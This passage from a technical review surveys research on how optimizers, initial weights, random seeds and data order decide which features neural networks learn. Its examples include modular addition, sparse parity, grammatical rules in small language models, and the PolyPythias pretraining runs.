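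Their theorem uses a linear loss, so every example keeps its full training signal, even after the network fits it. Gradient starvation therefore can't explain the difference, which arises because the sign update enlarges the smaller entries of the gradient.

In experiments with ordinary losses, networks often learned the weaker feature better with Adam than with SGD. For the images of digits and vehicles, the worst-group score was 14.2% with Adam and 0.8% with SGD. Retraining the last layer raised these scores to 84.7% and 71.0%. In another task, coloured patches identified the digits, and the researchers swapped the colours at test time. Accuracy was 86% with Adam and 66.6% with SGD. But the network trained with Adam still relied mostly on the wrong feature in the digit-and-vehicle task, and Adam made no visible difference in the two-moons example.

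### Muon and the cost of equal learning

Muon is a newer optimizer for weight matrices. It splits each update into singular directions, like those in the linear networks discussed earlier, and makes them all about the same size. This removes the advantage that a strong feature gets from its larger gradient.

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, solve a linear model with classes of unequal frequency. In one example, the classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data. By the time gradient descent has learned 90% of the most frequent class's component, it has learned 70% of the rarest one's. An idealised form of Muon learns all three at the same speed and finishes the rarest first, because its target value is the smallest. Both methods eventually reach the same solution, so here gradient descent only delays learning the rarer classes'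 components.

The same researchers found that Muon did better than SGD on rare groups in several image and text datasets. Its advantage over Adam was much less consistent. Muon learned rare words faster than Adam in a small language model, but Adam did slightly better on a sentence-comparison task and about as well on CelebA.

Equal learning can also make a network rely more on an unwanted feature. In the experiment with digits and pixels, Dragutinović and colleagues found that Muon began using the pixel earlier than SGD and ended up relying on it more. When they made the pixel brighter, the ranking reversed, because SGD then learned the pixel first while Muon still learned some of the digit's shape. So which optimizer is better depends on whether the useful feature is the stronger one.

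On some tasks, learning everything at once prevented a network from finding a shared rule. In one example, a small transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, it handled steps of −2, which it had not seen in training, nearly as well as steps of 2, but when trained with Muon it performed poorly on them.

Muon may no longer treat features equally in ordinary training with small batches. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that gradient noise can restore the preference for strong features. For example, if two gradient components of sizes 4 and 1 are each replaced by their sign, both updates equal 1. If noise with a standard deviation of 10 is added before taking the sign, the average updates are about 0.31 and 0.08, so their ratio is again close to 4 to 1.

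The noise makes a feature's strength matter again, but not its initial alignment. In the equations for linear networks, idealised Muon trained on the full dataset gives u, the singular value of a single layer, the same constant growth rate u′ for every feature. With strong noise, early growth follows u′ = A, the growth law at order 1, where A is the feature's strength. Stronger features therefore grow faster, but an initial lead between equally strong features doesn't widen. These results don't show what Muon does in nonlinear networks, where a curved activation can give a growth order of 3 or more.

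In larger networks, Jacobs and Burkholz measured the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that contribute substantially to a matrix. Smaller batches gave lower ranks in image transformers and in a 162-million-parameter language model, as expected if the networks learned fewer weak features. In the language model, however, quadrupling the batch size at a fixed learning rate raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%.

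## Can the winner be predicted from the initial weights?

If initial alignment decides which feature wins, we should be able to predict the winner before training starts. Photographs are a poor test because nobody knows in advance which directions represent wheels and headlights. Researchers have therefore used modular addition, a small arithmetic task for which they can list every possible feature.

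### Modular addition

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with p hours, the answer is the remainder after dividing x + y by p, written (x + y) mod p. With p = 23, for example, 15 + 12 gives 27, so the answer is 4. The network has to choose one of p answers. It receives x and y as unrelated symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that 15 lies between 14 and 16.

Trained networks usually solve the task by arranging the numbers around circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number t is at the angle 2πkt/p. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a full turn doesn't change the position on the circle, just as adding p doesn't change the answer in the task. If p is prime, k can be any whole number from 1 to p − 1, but frequencies k and p − k give mirror images of the same circle. There are therefore (p − 1)/2 different circles, which is 11 for p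 = 23 and 29 for p = 59.

The frequencies are the features here, and the full dataset makes them all equally strong. Multiplying every number by 2, modulo p, keeps the addition table correct but turns the circle with frequency 1 into the circle with frequency 2. Similar relabellings turn any frequency into any other. So kappa is 1, and only the initial weights can favour one frequency over another. If the network trains on a random subset of the pairs, the choice of subset can also favour some frequencies slightly.

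### Which circles survive?

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained networks with p = 59 on 80% of the pairs. Each number had its own list of 128 trainable weights, called its embedding, and the embeddings of x and y fed into a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Ding and colleagues measured each circle's signal, the squared size of that frequency's component in the embeddings. All 29 circles started with similar signals. By the end of training, three to five circles remained, and the signals of the others had shrunk to almost nothing.

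Each frequency's initial signal is the sum of 128 random terms, so it typically differs from the average by only about 9%. To test whether such small differences matter, Ding and colleagues drew 10 sets of embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, each time changing the other initial weights and the choice of training pairs. A frequency's survival rate had a correlation of 0.85 with its initial signal.

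They then changed the signals directly. A frequency survived in nearly every run when they made its initial signal much larger than the rest, and rarely survived when they made it much smaller. This is good evidence that the initial signal affects the outcome and isn't just correlated with it. In another test, they gave two frequencies substantial signals and set all the others to one millionth. The frequency with the larger signal always survived, and the other survived more often when its own signal was larger. Sometimes, however, a frequency that had started near zero grew back during training.

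Ding and colleagues used strong weight decay, which made every signal shrink during the first four steps of training. The signals that shrank least were also more likely to survive. How closely the initial embeddings resembled a circle had no clear effect.

Weight decay changes how features compete. When Ding and colleagues trained without it, all the frequencies survived and the network failed on new pairs. As they increased it, fewer survived. After about 1,000 steps, the training signal reaching the embeddings was close to zero, and weight decay caused most of the remaining change. In the growth law, by contrast, a losing feature stays near its initial size and does not have to be removed.

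The circles also work in combination. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one circle from a trained network, it could no longer do the task. With two circles, its loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero. In the car example, by contrast, either wheels or headlights alone are enough for most images.

Another experiment tested whether the winning frequencies already had an advantage before training. Ding and colleagues trained a network, found its two strongest circles, and then removed all other frequencies from the initial embeddings and trained again. The network learned the task with just those two circles, and faster than before. When they kept two random frequencies instead, the network had difficulty learning the task and ended up with at least three circles. The winners therefore had some advantage at the start, although the researchers had to train a network to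 identify them.

More circles survived when the embeddings were larger. Ding and colleagues compare the embedding dimension to the resources of an ecosystem, where more resources support more species. Smaller embeddings also give some frequencies a clearer lead at the start, which might be another reason fewer circles survive. The initial signals typically differ from their average by 25% with 16 weights per number, compared with 9% with 128.

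### Equations for the competition

Ding and colleagues also looked for equations that describe how the signals affect each other. They began with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for populations of predators and prey. These had so many adjustable constants that the calculated paths soon became unstable. A linear system worked better:

x_i′ = a_i1 x_1 + a_i2 x_2 + … + b_i

x_i is the signal of frequency i. A large signal at frequency j helps frequency i grow if a_ij is positive and holds it back if a_ij is negative. A version with most of these constants equal to zero still followed the measured signals fairly well over the first 1,000 steps. Some pairs of circles helped each other and others competed.

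Ding and colleagues estimated the constants in these equations from the same paths that the equations reproduce, so the good fit doesn't show that the equations can predict a new run from its initial signals.

### Competition inside a neuron

In a simpler network, every frequency survives and the competition happens within each neuron. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network with p = 23 and 512 ReLU neurons on all 529 pairs (x, y). Each neuron has one input weight for every number. It adds the weights for x and y, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by 23 output weights, one for each possible answer.

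Each neuron started with a random mixture of all 11 frequencies. After training, its input weights and output weights each followed a cosine wave, both with the same single frequency. Together, the neurons covered all 11 frequencies.

Chance therefore determines what each neuron learns but hardly affects what the whole network learns. If every neuron is equally likely to end up with any of the 11 frequencies, the probability that a network with 512 neurons misses any of them is less than 1 in 10^20. A network with 20 neurons would miss one or two on average. The lucky neurons in *Feature Purification* divide up the features in much the same way.

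Two differences probably explain why Ding and colleagues' networks lost most of their frequencies. Their neurons all read from the same embeddings, so a frequency that disappears there is lost to every neuron. Ding and colleagues also used strong weight decay, which penalises circles the network doesn't need.

### Size and phase

He and colleagues analyse a quadratic activation, σ(s) = s², to explain why one frequency wins. For each frequency, a neuron's input weights contain a wave α cos(ωj + φ) and its output weights contain a wave β cos(ωj + ψ), where j runs over the numbers and ω is 2πk/p. Each frequency in a neuron therefore has two sizes, α and β, and two phases, φ and ψ.

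The neuron is useful only if its input and output phases match. It adds its input weights for x and y and squares the sum, which produces a wave in x + y with phase 2φ. The output weights favour the correct answer, j = x + y, if their phase ψ equals 2φ. We measure the misalignment, D = 2φ − ψ, as an angle between 0 and 180 degrees.

While all the weights are small, the frequencies within a neuron grow independently, and so do the neurons, much as dormant neurons do in Alternating Gradient Flows. Each frequency follows

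- α′ = 2p α β cos D
- β′ = p α² cos D
- D′ = −p (4β + α²/β) sin D

(He and colleagues print a minus sign between the two terms in the last bracket, but their equations for the separate phases give a plus.)

The sizes grow faster as the phases come into alignment. Once α² is about 2β², the second equation becomes β′ = 2p β² cos D, which is the growth law with order 3 and strength 2p cos D. Every frequency has the same strength once its phases match, but a misaligned frequency grows more slowly at the start.

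Corollary 6.1 of He and colleagues' paper concerns a neuron whose frequencies all start with the same size. With high probability, the frequency with the smallest initial misalignment comes to dominate the others in a time of order log p / (p × initial size), up to further logarithmic factors. The probability of failure shrinks like a power of 1/p. The result assumes a quadratic activation, very small initial weights, training on all the pairs, and gradient descent with very small steps.

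The assumption of equal sizes removes much of the luck in an ordinary network. Solving the equations with α and β equal at the start shows how much time misalignment costs:

| Initial misalignment | Extra time to become large |
|---|---|
| 0° | none |
| 45° | 5% |
| 90° | 21% |
| 135° | 65% |

The time a frequency needs is inversely proportional to its initial size. A frequency that starts 90 degrees out of phase can therefore beat a perfectly aligned one if its α and β are both more than 21% larger. If the initial weights come from a bell curve, the sizes of two frequencies in the same layer differ by at least that much in about 81% of cases. So a prediction based on phase alone would probably often be wrong in an ordinary network.

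He and colleagues also found in simulations that both quantities matter. They tracked every frequency in one neuron from random initial weights, and the winning frequency had started with a fairly large size and a small misalignment. When they varied the two quantities systematically, larger size and smaller misalignment both led to a larger wave after 10,000 steps.

### What holds for ReLU

The quadratic activation is easier to analyse but works less well in practice. He et al. report that a few neurons with well-matched phases grow much faster than the others and dominate the output, which makes training unstable. In their main experiments, which use ReLU, each neuron settles on a single frequency.

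The proof for ReLU covers only a neuron that starts with a single frequency and matching phases. For large p, the gradient also pushes the neuron's input weights towards multiples of that frequency, but the push towards the r-th multiple is smaller by a factor of order r². The original frequency therefore stays dominant, with small amounts of the others mixed in. This explains why a ReLU neuron keeps its frequency, but not which frequency would become dominant if it started with a random mixture.

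Early alignment may explain how the initial weights could determine which frequency a neuron learns, even without a growth order of 3. They would do so if single-frequency waves are among the extremal vectors in modular addition, but nobody has yet proved this for neurons that start with all the frequencies.

He and colleagues also trained a ReLU network on 75% of the pairs with strong weight decay. The network first memorised these pairs and only later learned to answer new ones, a delay called grokking. By the end of memorisation, after about 2,200 steps, most of the winning frequencies were already visible among noise. Weight decay then removed much of the noise, and accuracy on new pairs rose. So the competition can be largely over before accuracy on new pairs starts to rise.

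### Sparse parity and lucky neurons

Some earlier work treated a wider network as more likely to have lucky initial weights. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, studied sparse parity. The task is like having a light bulb and n switches, of which only k control the bulb. Flipping any one of these k switches always changes the bulb's state. The network sees random settings of the switches and has to learn which ones matter. This is hard because the bulb's state is uncorrelated with any group of fewer than k switches.

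Edelman and colleagues gave each neuron non-zero initial weights on only s of the n inputs. When s is at least k, some neurons may have non-zero weights on all k relevant inputs. These neurons are lucky because they need less data to find the relevant inputs. If n = 50, k = 3 and s = 10, each neuron has about a 0.6% chance of being lucky. The chance of having at least one lucky neuron is 46% in a network with 100 neurons and 99.8% in one with 1,000.

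They proved that width and data can partly replace each other in this way. When they trained 50 networks for each combination of width and dataset size, wider networks succeeded with less data. Extra neurons help here because there is only one pattern to find, so the added neurons can't give an advantage to a stronger competitor.

In this task, anyone who knows the relevant switches can identify the lucky neurons at initialization from their non-zero weights. This is much harder when the features are unknown.

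### Which neurons become important?

The name "lottery ticket" comes from work on pruning, the removal of weights from a trained network. Frankle and Carbin showed in 2019 that a large network contains a much smaller one that can reach similar accuracy when trained by itself, as Pinson (2026) recounts in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*. The smaller network has to start from the initial weights it had in the large one, which suggests that those weights were lucky.

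*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) examines such small networks on a task where each feature corresponds to a known pattern of positive and negative weights. When the pruned network was reset to its starting weights, the places that would end up holding an exact pattern were already much closer to it. This supports the idea of a head start, but it is not a forecast, because pruning uses the trained network to decide which weights to keep.

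Pinson tested how well the initial weights of a ReLU network predict which neurons become large. The network had 250 neurons and learned to separate greyscale photographs of aeroplanes and cats from photographs of cars and birds. Early in training, each neuron has a target direction, set by the images that activate it, as in the early alignment phase. Let δ be the angle between the neuron's weight vector and this target, and let a be the product of the sizes of its input and output weights. While the error is still large, a grows approximately as

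a′ = λ g a cos δ

where λ is the learning rate and g is the length of the target vector.

This is exponential growth, or growth order 2, but alignment affects the rate of growth instead of the starting size. If one neuron has cos δ = 0.95, another has cos δ = 0.5, and neither turns any further, the second grows 38-fold in the time the first grows a thousandfold. Both actually keep turning towards their targets, so the gap is smaller. The first neurons to become large reduce the error, which weakens the training signal for the rest.

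With 200 training images and very small initial weights, cos δ at initialization largely predicted a neuron's final size. Cos δ measured after 500 steps, before the loss had started to fall, predicted it even better. Pinson still found the relationship with a more typical initialization scale, where it was weaker, and with 2,000 images, where it was weaker still. These comparisons are based on plots, without an overall accuracy figure.

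Pinson gives two reasons why such predictions can't be perfect. Groups of neurons that respond to different images develop at different speeds, so a neuron that looks unimportant at step 500 may belong to a slow group. The target directions can also change once the loss falls, so some neurons that didn't develop earlier can do so then.

Predicting a neuron's size is also easier than predicting what the network will learn. In the experiment with very small weights, Pinson could merge the 250 neurons into 150 with only a 0.1% increase in loss, because many of them had ended up pointing the same way. The network uses the same features whichever neuron in such a group becomes largest.

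### Early signs in language models

In language models, researchers usually have to extract the features first, often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, at many points in training. Features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. A group of about 50 long-lived features was largely fixed by the end of that first 1%.

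*Features have life history. And we should care* follows features over time by training a new sparse autoencoder at each checkpoint and matching features that respond to the same text. Its results show that we can learn a lot about some of the final features from an early measurement. But the models had already taken more than 1,000 training steps before this measurement, so the data may have determined these features and the initial weights may have had little influence.

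The features that a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on its own random seed. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of the features recurred across seeds in the most stable setting, but almost none did when the autoencoder could use 256 features at once. Some apparent changes in a model's features may therefore come from the autoencoder used to measure them. Six statistics from a single trained autoencoder could distinguish a feature that recurred from one that didn't 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a prediction based only on how often each feature is active. Because these statistics are measured after training, they don't show that the initial weights would also predict which features recur.

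### The same direction with a different balance

Even in a small network with known features, the initial direction of each neuron may not be enough to predict its role. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) shows this by rescaling neurons' weights without changing the network's initial output. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's outer weight a by 10 and divide its input weights w by 10, the neuron still computes the same function. But gradient descent now changes the neuron's direction much faster, because its turning speed is proportional to a divided by the length of w.

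In one experiment, Wang trained eight neurons to imitate a single target neuron. The eight started in the same direction and contributed equally to the output. When all eight had the same balance between their input and output weights, they learned the target in equal shares. Wang then gave one neuron a large output weight and small input weights, and gave the other seven small output weights and large input weights. That one neuron learned the target alone, and the contributions of the other seven fell to zero. Both networks ended up making the same predictions.

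The chosen neuron had an outer weight of about 5.66 and an input weight vector of length 0.022, while the other seven had these two values swapped. For the same error, the chosen neuron therefore turned about 65,000 times as fast. Its initial alignment with the target, measured as the inner product w · v, was 256 times smaller than that of the others, so ranking the neurons by this measure would have put the winner last.

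Wang proves that the chosen neuron takes over if the inputs follow a bell curve, there is one target feature, all the neurons start out pointing in the same direction and within 60 degrees of that feature, and the imbalance is large enough. The slower neurons never catch up because the fast one removes the error before they can turn.

A second experiment had two target features and eight neurons with different initial directions. Whether Wang gave the favourable balance to neurons 1 and 4 or to neurons 2 and 3, the favoured pair learned the two features for all 20 random seeds at every imbalance tested. Initial direction still mattered, because when Wang favoured neurons 1 and 2, which both started closer to the first feature, other neurons sometimes kept part of the second feature.

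These results are consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, which fixes every outer weight at 1 and so rules out this kind of rescaling, but they limit how far we can apply its rule to networks that train both layers. To predict the winner in those networks, we need to know each neuron's direction, the size of its contribution and the balance between its layers. Ordinary random initialization would rarely produce imbalances as opposite as Wang's, but outer weights vary between neurons, so some neurons will turn faster than others.

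Wang's experiments changed which neurons learned the features, but the network still learned both. Wang did not test whether balance also affects which feature a network learns when one is enough. It might, because a fast-turning neuron near the weaker feature could reduce the error first.

### How accurate are the predictions?

The most accurate predictions from initial weights, with correlations of about 0.95 or higher, are for Tsikouras and colleagues' linear task. These predictions use each neuron's initial size as well as its alignment. They concern how the task is divided among the neurons, and there is little uncertainty about what the network as a whole will learn.

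For the choice between features, the best evidence is the correlation of 0.85 between initial signal and survival rate in modular addition, which means that initial signal accounts for about 72% of the variation in survival rates. Those rates are averages over many runs, and individual runs are harder to predict. Ding and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate surviving frequencies from losing ones using their initial signals and early growth, and it was 83.8% accurate. But only three to five of the 29 frequencies survive, so predicting that every frequency would disappear would be right 83% to 90% of the time. Ding and colleagues don't report this baseline. Unless they gave the classifier equal numbers of survivors and losers, its accuracy is no better than this guess.

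Better measurements of the embeddings could improve predictions only to a limited extent, because the same embeddings led to different survivors when the other initial weights and the training pairs changed. For a single run, it may be more useful to measure alignment again after a little training, as Pinson did at step 500. By then, the measurement also reflects how the data and the rest of the network have changed the initial weights.

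## Does the data or the random seed decide in image and language models?

Researchers can list every feature in modular addition but not in photographs or sentences, so they test image and language models indirectly. They build a training set in which two known patterns predict the label equally well, train several copies of a network on it, and check which pattern each copy has learned. If every copy learns the same one, the data or the architecture determines which one it is. If the copies differ, the cause is something random. It could be the initial weights or the order of the training data, but only an effect of the initial weights is relevant to initial alignment.

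### Colour, shape and texture

In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen generated images of objects, each with a shape, a texture and a colour. In one experiment, two features always went together (every triangle was red, for example), so either was enough to predict the label. The third varied independently. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on 4,900 such images. They then measured how decodable each feature was, meaning how well a linear classifier could recover it from the trained network's internal outputs.

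One of the two features was always much more decodable than the other. When colour and shape both predicted the label, colour was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet and shape much less so. When shape and texture both predicted it, shape won. In some layers of AlexNet, the losing feature was less decodable than before training. Gradient starvation can explain why a losing feature stops growing, but not why a network loses information it had at the start. The cause may be the weight decay used in these experiments, or the changes that the winning feature causes in layers that both features share.

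In untrained networks, colour was also the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture. AlexNet and ResNet-50 gave the same ranking despite their different architectures and weights, so the ranking probably comes from the images and from properties that the two architectures share. That makes it closer to a difference in strength than to initial alignment, with colour reaching the upper layers more clearly than texture.

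Each decoding result for the vision networks is an average over five splits of the images into training and validation sets. Hermann and Lampinen write that they fixed the initial weights across experiments, so these runs may all have started from the same weights. The results are good evidence that some features beat others for reasons unrelated to the seed, but they don't show how often different initial weights would reverse the outcome.

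They also compared networks trained on images where only one feature predicted the label. For each network, they measured how differently it responded to each pair of images, and correlated these measurements between networks. The average correlation was 0.62 for networks trained to recognise shape and 0.41 for texture. The networks therefore represented texture, the harder feature, less consistently across runs, even when no other feature predicted the label.

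### Reliable features and easy features

In practice, two features rarely predict a label equally well, and a network doesn't always rely more on the better predictor. Hermann and Lampinen trained a five-layer network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each list contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other half contained a hard feature, which requires comparing values to see whether they differ. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label in only 80% of examples and the hard feature matched it in 90%.

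*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how well it predicts the label) from its availability (how readily a network can extract it). It varies the two independently and finds that a network can rely on a more available feature over a more predictive one.

The growth law allows this too. Suppose a feature of size z points to the correct one of two classes with probability p and to the wrong one otherwise. The misleading examples cancel part of the growth, so the feature's strength is proportional to (2p − 1) z^q. With q = 4, a feature that is right 80% of the time is as strong as one that is right 90% of the time if it is only about 7% larger. Difficulty is harder to fit into the theory. A feature that depends on whether two values differ isn't a single direction in the input, so the theory doesn't define an alignment or a strength for it.

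A hard feature can also look like a losing feature even when the network has learned it perfectly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network to compute two features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Each feature had its own output and training signal, so learning one couldn't remove the signal for the other.

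By the end of training, the network predicted both features perfectly on new examples. But across ten seeds, the easy feature explained far more of the variation in the last hidden layer than the hard one did. The variation explained by the easy feature kept growing while the network was learning the hard one. In a plot of one network's two main directions of variation, only the easy feature was visible.

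The order of learning explained part of the gap, which narrowed but remained when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first. It disappeared only when they also counted all the variation due to the four inputs that the hard feature depends on, since a network can compute such a feature in several ways. They found similar biases in image networks and transformers, although some combinations of architecture, optimizer and task reversed them. Methods that look for features in the main directions of variation, such as the one Jiang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, could therefore miss a hard feature that the network uses.

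### One hundred copies of BERT

Strong evidence suggests that random choices matter in language models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On new examples from the same source as the training data, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the examples.

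A model can often solve these examples by assuming that the second sentence follows from the first if all its words appear in the first. This shortcut fails when word order matters. For instance, "The judge thanked the actor" doesn't imply "The actor thanked the judge". McCoy and colleagues tested the copies on sentence pairs of this kind, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Type of sentence pair | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean |
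|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The seed made a large difference for four of the five types but almost none for passives, because nearly every copy used the shortcut there. Random choices in fine-tuning barely changed what the model had learned about passives from the training data and BERT's pretraining.

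The copies did not divide neatly into those that used syntax and those that used the shortcut, because many must have had intermediate scores on the swapped sentences. If every copy had scored either 0% or 66%, a mean of 19% would imply a standard deviation of about 30 points, but the actual figure was 17. There is still some evidence for two distinct kinds of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that later researchers divided the copies by whether they could be connected through weights that keep the loss low. This gave essentially the same two groups as dividing them by their scores on these sentences.

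This experiment provides little evidence about initial alignment inside the network, because all 100 copies started from the same pretrained BERT weights. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the classifier, a single linear layer on top of BERT. Fine-tuning may also be close to the lazy regime, where the growth law doesn't apply. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the copies would have differed even more if BERT's pretraining had also been repeated with different seeds.

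### Two grammatical rules

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models from random weights, so the seed could affect every layer. The models learned to turn statements into questions. English speakers do this with a hierarchical rule, which depends on the structure of the sentence. They move the main verb to the front, so "The dog that has barked is asleep" becomes "Is the dog that has barked asleep?" A linear rule moves the first auxiliary, which gives "Has the dog that barked is asleep?" Both rules gave the same answer on the training questions. The researchers then tested the models on sentences where only the hierarchical rule was correct.

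The models also learned to copy statements, and the researchers varied the structure of these statements to favour one rule or the other. Statements with a clause between the subject and the main verb, as in the example about the dog, favoured the hierarchical rule. None of the 50 seeds led to the hierarchical rule when there were no such statements, but most models learned that rule when all the copied statements had this structure.

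With a mixture of statements, the outcome depended on the seed. When 10% of the statements favoured the linear rule, for example, some models settled near 0% accuracy on the test sentences and others near 100%. Many others never settled, and their accuracy fluctuated throughout training. Qin and colleagues found that every stable run in these mixtures consistently followed one of the two rules. The data therefore determined how likely each outcome was and how much the seed could affect it.

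The timing differs from that in the theory of initial alignment. In 30 runs on the original version of the dataset, every model followed the linear rule when its training loss levelled off. The models diverged only later, when some began to apply the hierarchical rule. The seed therefore affected whether the hierarchical rule later replaced the linear one, but not which rule came first. In Allen-Zhu and Li's analysis, by contrast, the feature that dominates early remains dominant.

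Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated the question task with 80 seeds for each setting. When 90% of the statements favoured the hierarchical rule, three-layer models mostly scored around 70%. Six-layer models split into two groups, most scoring 100% and some 0%. Adding layers therefore made most models more accurate, but different seeds could still lead to different rules.

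Zhao and colleagues found similar splits in tasks without two competing rules. In one, they trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. The smallest models always failed. Successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, and their share then rose gradually with size. Successful and failed runs still formed two groups when the team measured error on a continuous scale, so the split wasn't just a result of marking each answer as right or wrong.

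They also tested a larger model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They randomised its final attention layer and output layer, then trained it further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds per mixture. With 5% multiple-choice questions, most models couldn't produce valid answers. With 10%, some models had near 0% accuracy and the rest scored about 25% (the level of guessing) or above. With more than 20%, all 80 models reached roughly the level of guessing or better. A version with 1.5 billion parameters reached this level with only 10%.

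If small initial differences grow, outcomes should fall into two separate groups, but other causes could also produce this pattern. Zhao and colleagues propose that abilities compete in small models because these models lack the capacity to learn everything. Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation doesn't depend on limited capacity. Under either explanation, larger models should give more consistent results, provided that the competing features differ in strength.

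### Initial weights or data order?

Most of these experiments changed the initial weights and the data order together. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) varied them separately, by fine-tuning BERT with every combination of a set of seeds for the classifier's weights and another set for the data order. Changing only the weights produced about as much variation in accuracy as changing only the order, and either produced only slightly less than changing both. If the two effects were equal and simply added up, changing one alone would give about 71% of the total standard deviation. The observed share was higher, which suggests that the effect of a set of weights depends on the order of the data.

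Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, made the same separation for models trained from scratch. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets, using five sets of initial weights and three data orders for each of 18 combinations of depth, width and weight decay. A model could solve the training examples either by checking that the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal or by checking that the brackets were properly nested. They then tested the models on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers but are not properly nested.

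Initial weights and data order had a similar influence on which rule a model followed. Changing either often moved accuracy on the test strings by at least 10 percentage points, and in extreme cases by more than 90. This is the clearest evidence here that the initial weights alone can change what a language model learns from ambiguous data.

In other settings, the seed hardly mattered. Every one-layer model trained with weight decay used the counting rule. Without weight decay, 18 of 30 one-layer models judged the test strings by their first symbol, which they didn't do on ordinary examples. Ranking models by depth, width and weight decay alone placed a model that followed the nesting rule above one that didn't 95% of the time. The seed therefore mattered most in a few settings where neither rule had a clear advantage. Similarly, in the formula for the weaker feature's chance of winning,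 the seed matters most when the two features are close in strength, although the formula doesn't deal with depth or weight decay.

Data order can split runs into two groups of outcomes even when the initial weights are identical. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes pretrained image models that learned to judge whether two objects are the same. The runs differed only in how the training examples were divided into batches. For one of the two best models, one of five seeds did much worse than the others on all three tests with unfamiliar images, and for the other model, two of five did. Finding two groups of outcomes is therefore not enough to conclude that initial alignment is responsible.

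It is less clear whether some initial weights are lucky in general. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) trained 15 models to add long numbers, using three sets of initial weights and five data orders. The results varied widely, and the paper likens the successful configurations to lucky tickets.

*The FID Lottery* (2026) finds that such luck depends strongly on the rest of the training run. The researchers trained an image generator with different initial weights, data orders and random noise. Changing only the initial weights produced about two thirds as much variation in image quality as changing all three. But the same initial weights could rank among the best three under one combination of data order and noise and among the worst three under another. Some initial weights were slightly better on average. These rankings concern image quality, not a choice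 between features, but they show why a prediction from initial weights alone may fail when training uses random batches. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem avoids this problem because every training step uses the whole training set.

The influence of the initial weights may also fade. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of initialization scale, optimizer, learning rate and other settings. It concludes that the effect of the initial weights on final performance depends on whether the training procedure preserves it.

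### Fifty pretraining runs

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the largest public comparison of complete language-model pretraining runs, shows much less variation. It added 45 runs to the Pythia models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the models trained for 143,000 steps on the same collection of text. Their accuracy, their internal representation of grammar and meaning, and the timing of the main stages of learning were similar across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, both at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in training loss.

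Models with similar accuracy can still give different answers, as the BERT models did. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the models' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. (It is unrelated to the strength ratio kappa.) Cohen's kappa was around 0.5 from about step 10,000 onwards. If two models spread their answers evenly over four options, this means they give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. The models may have learned different features, but small models also give several options similar probabilities on many questions, so tiny differences could change the answer. The study did not use questions designed to distinguish between two rules.

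Each of these seeds changed both the initial weights and the data. The training code shuffled documents before joining them into sequences, so the sequences themselves differed between models, as well as their order. To separate the two factors, researchers can use additional runs of the 160-million-parameter model that supposedly changed only the initial weights or only the data order.

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used these runs to study how much different kinds of text contribute to learning at each stage. The overall pattern was stable in both sets of runs, though it varied slightly more when the data order changed. The researchers suggest that data order may matter somewhat more than the initial weights.

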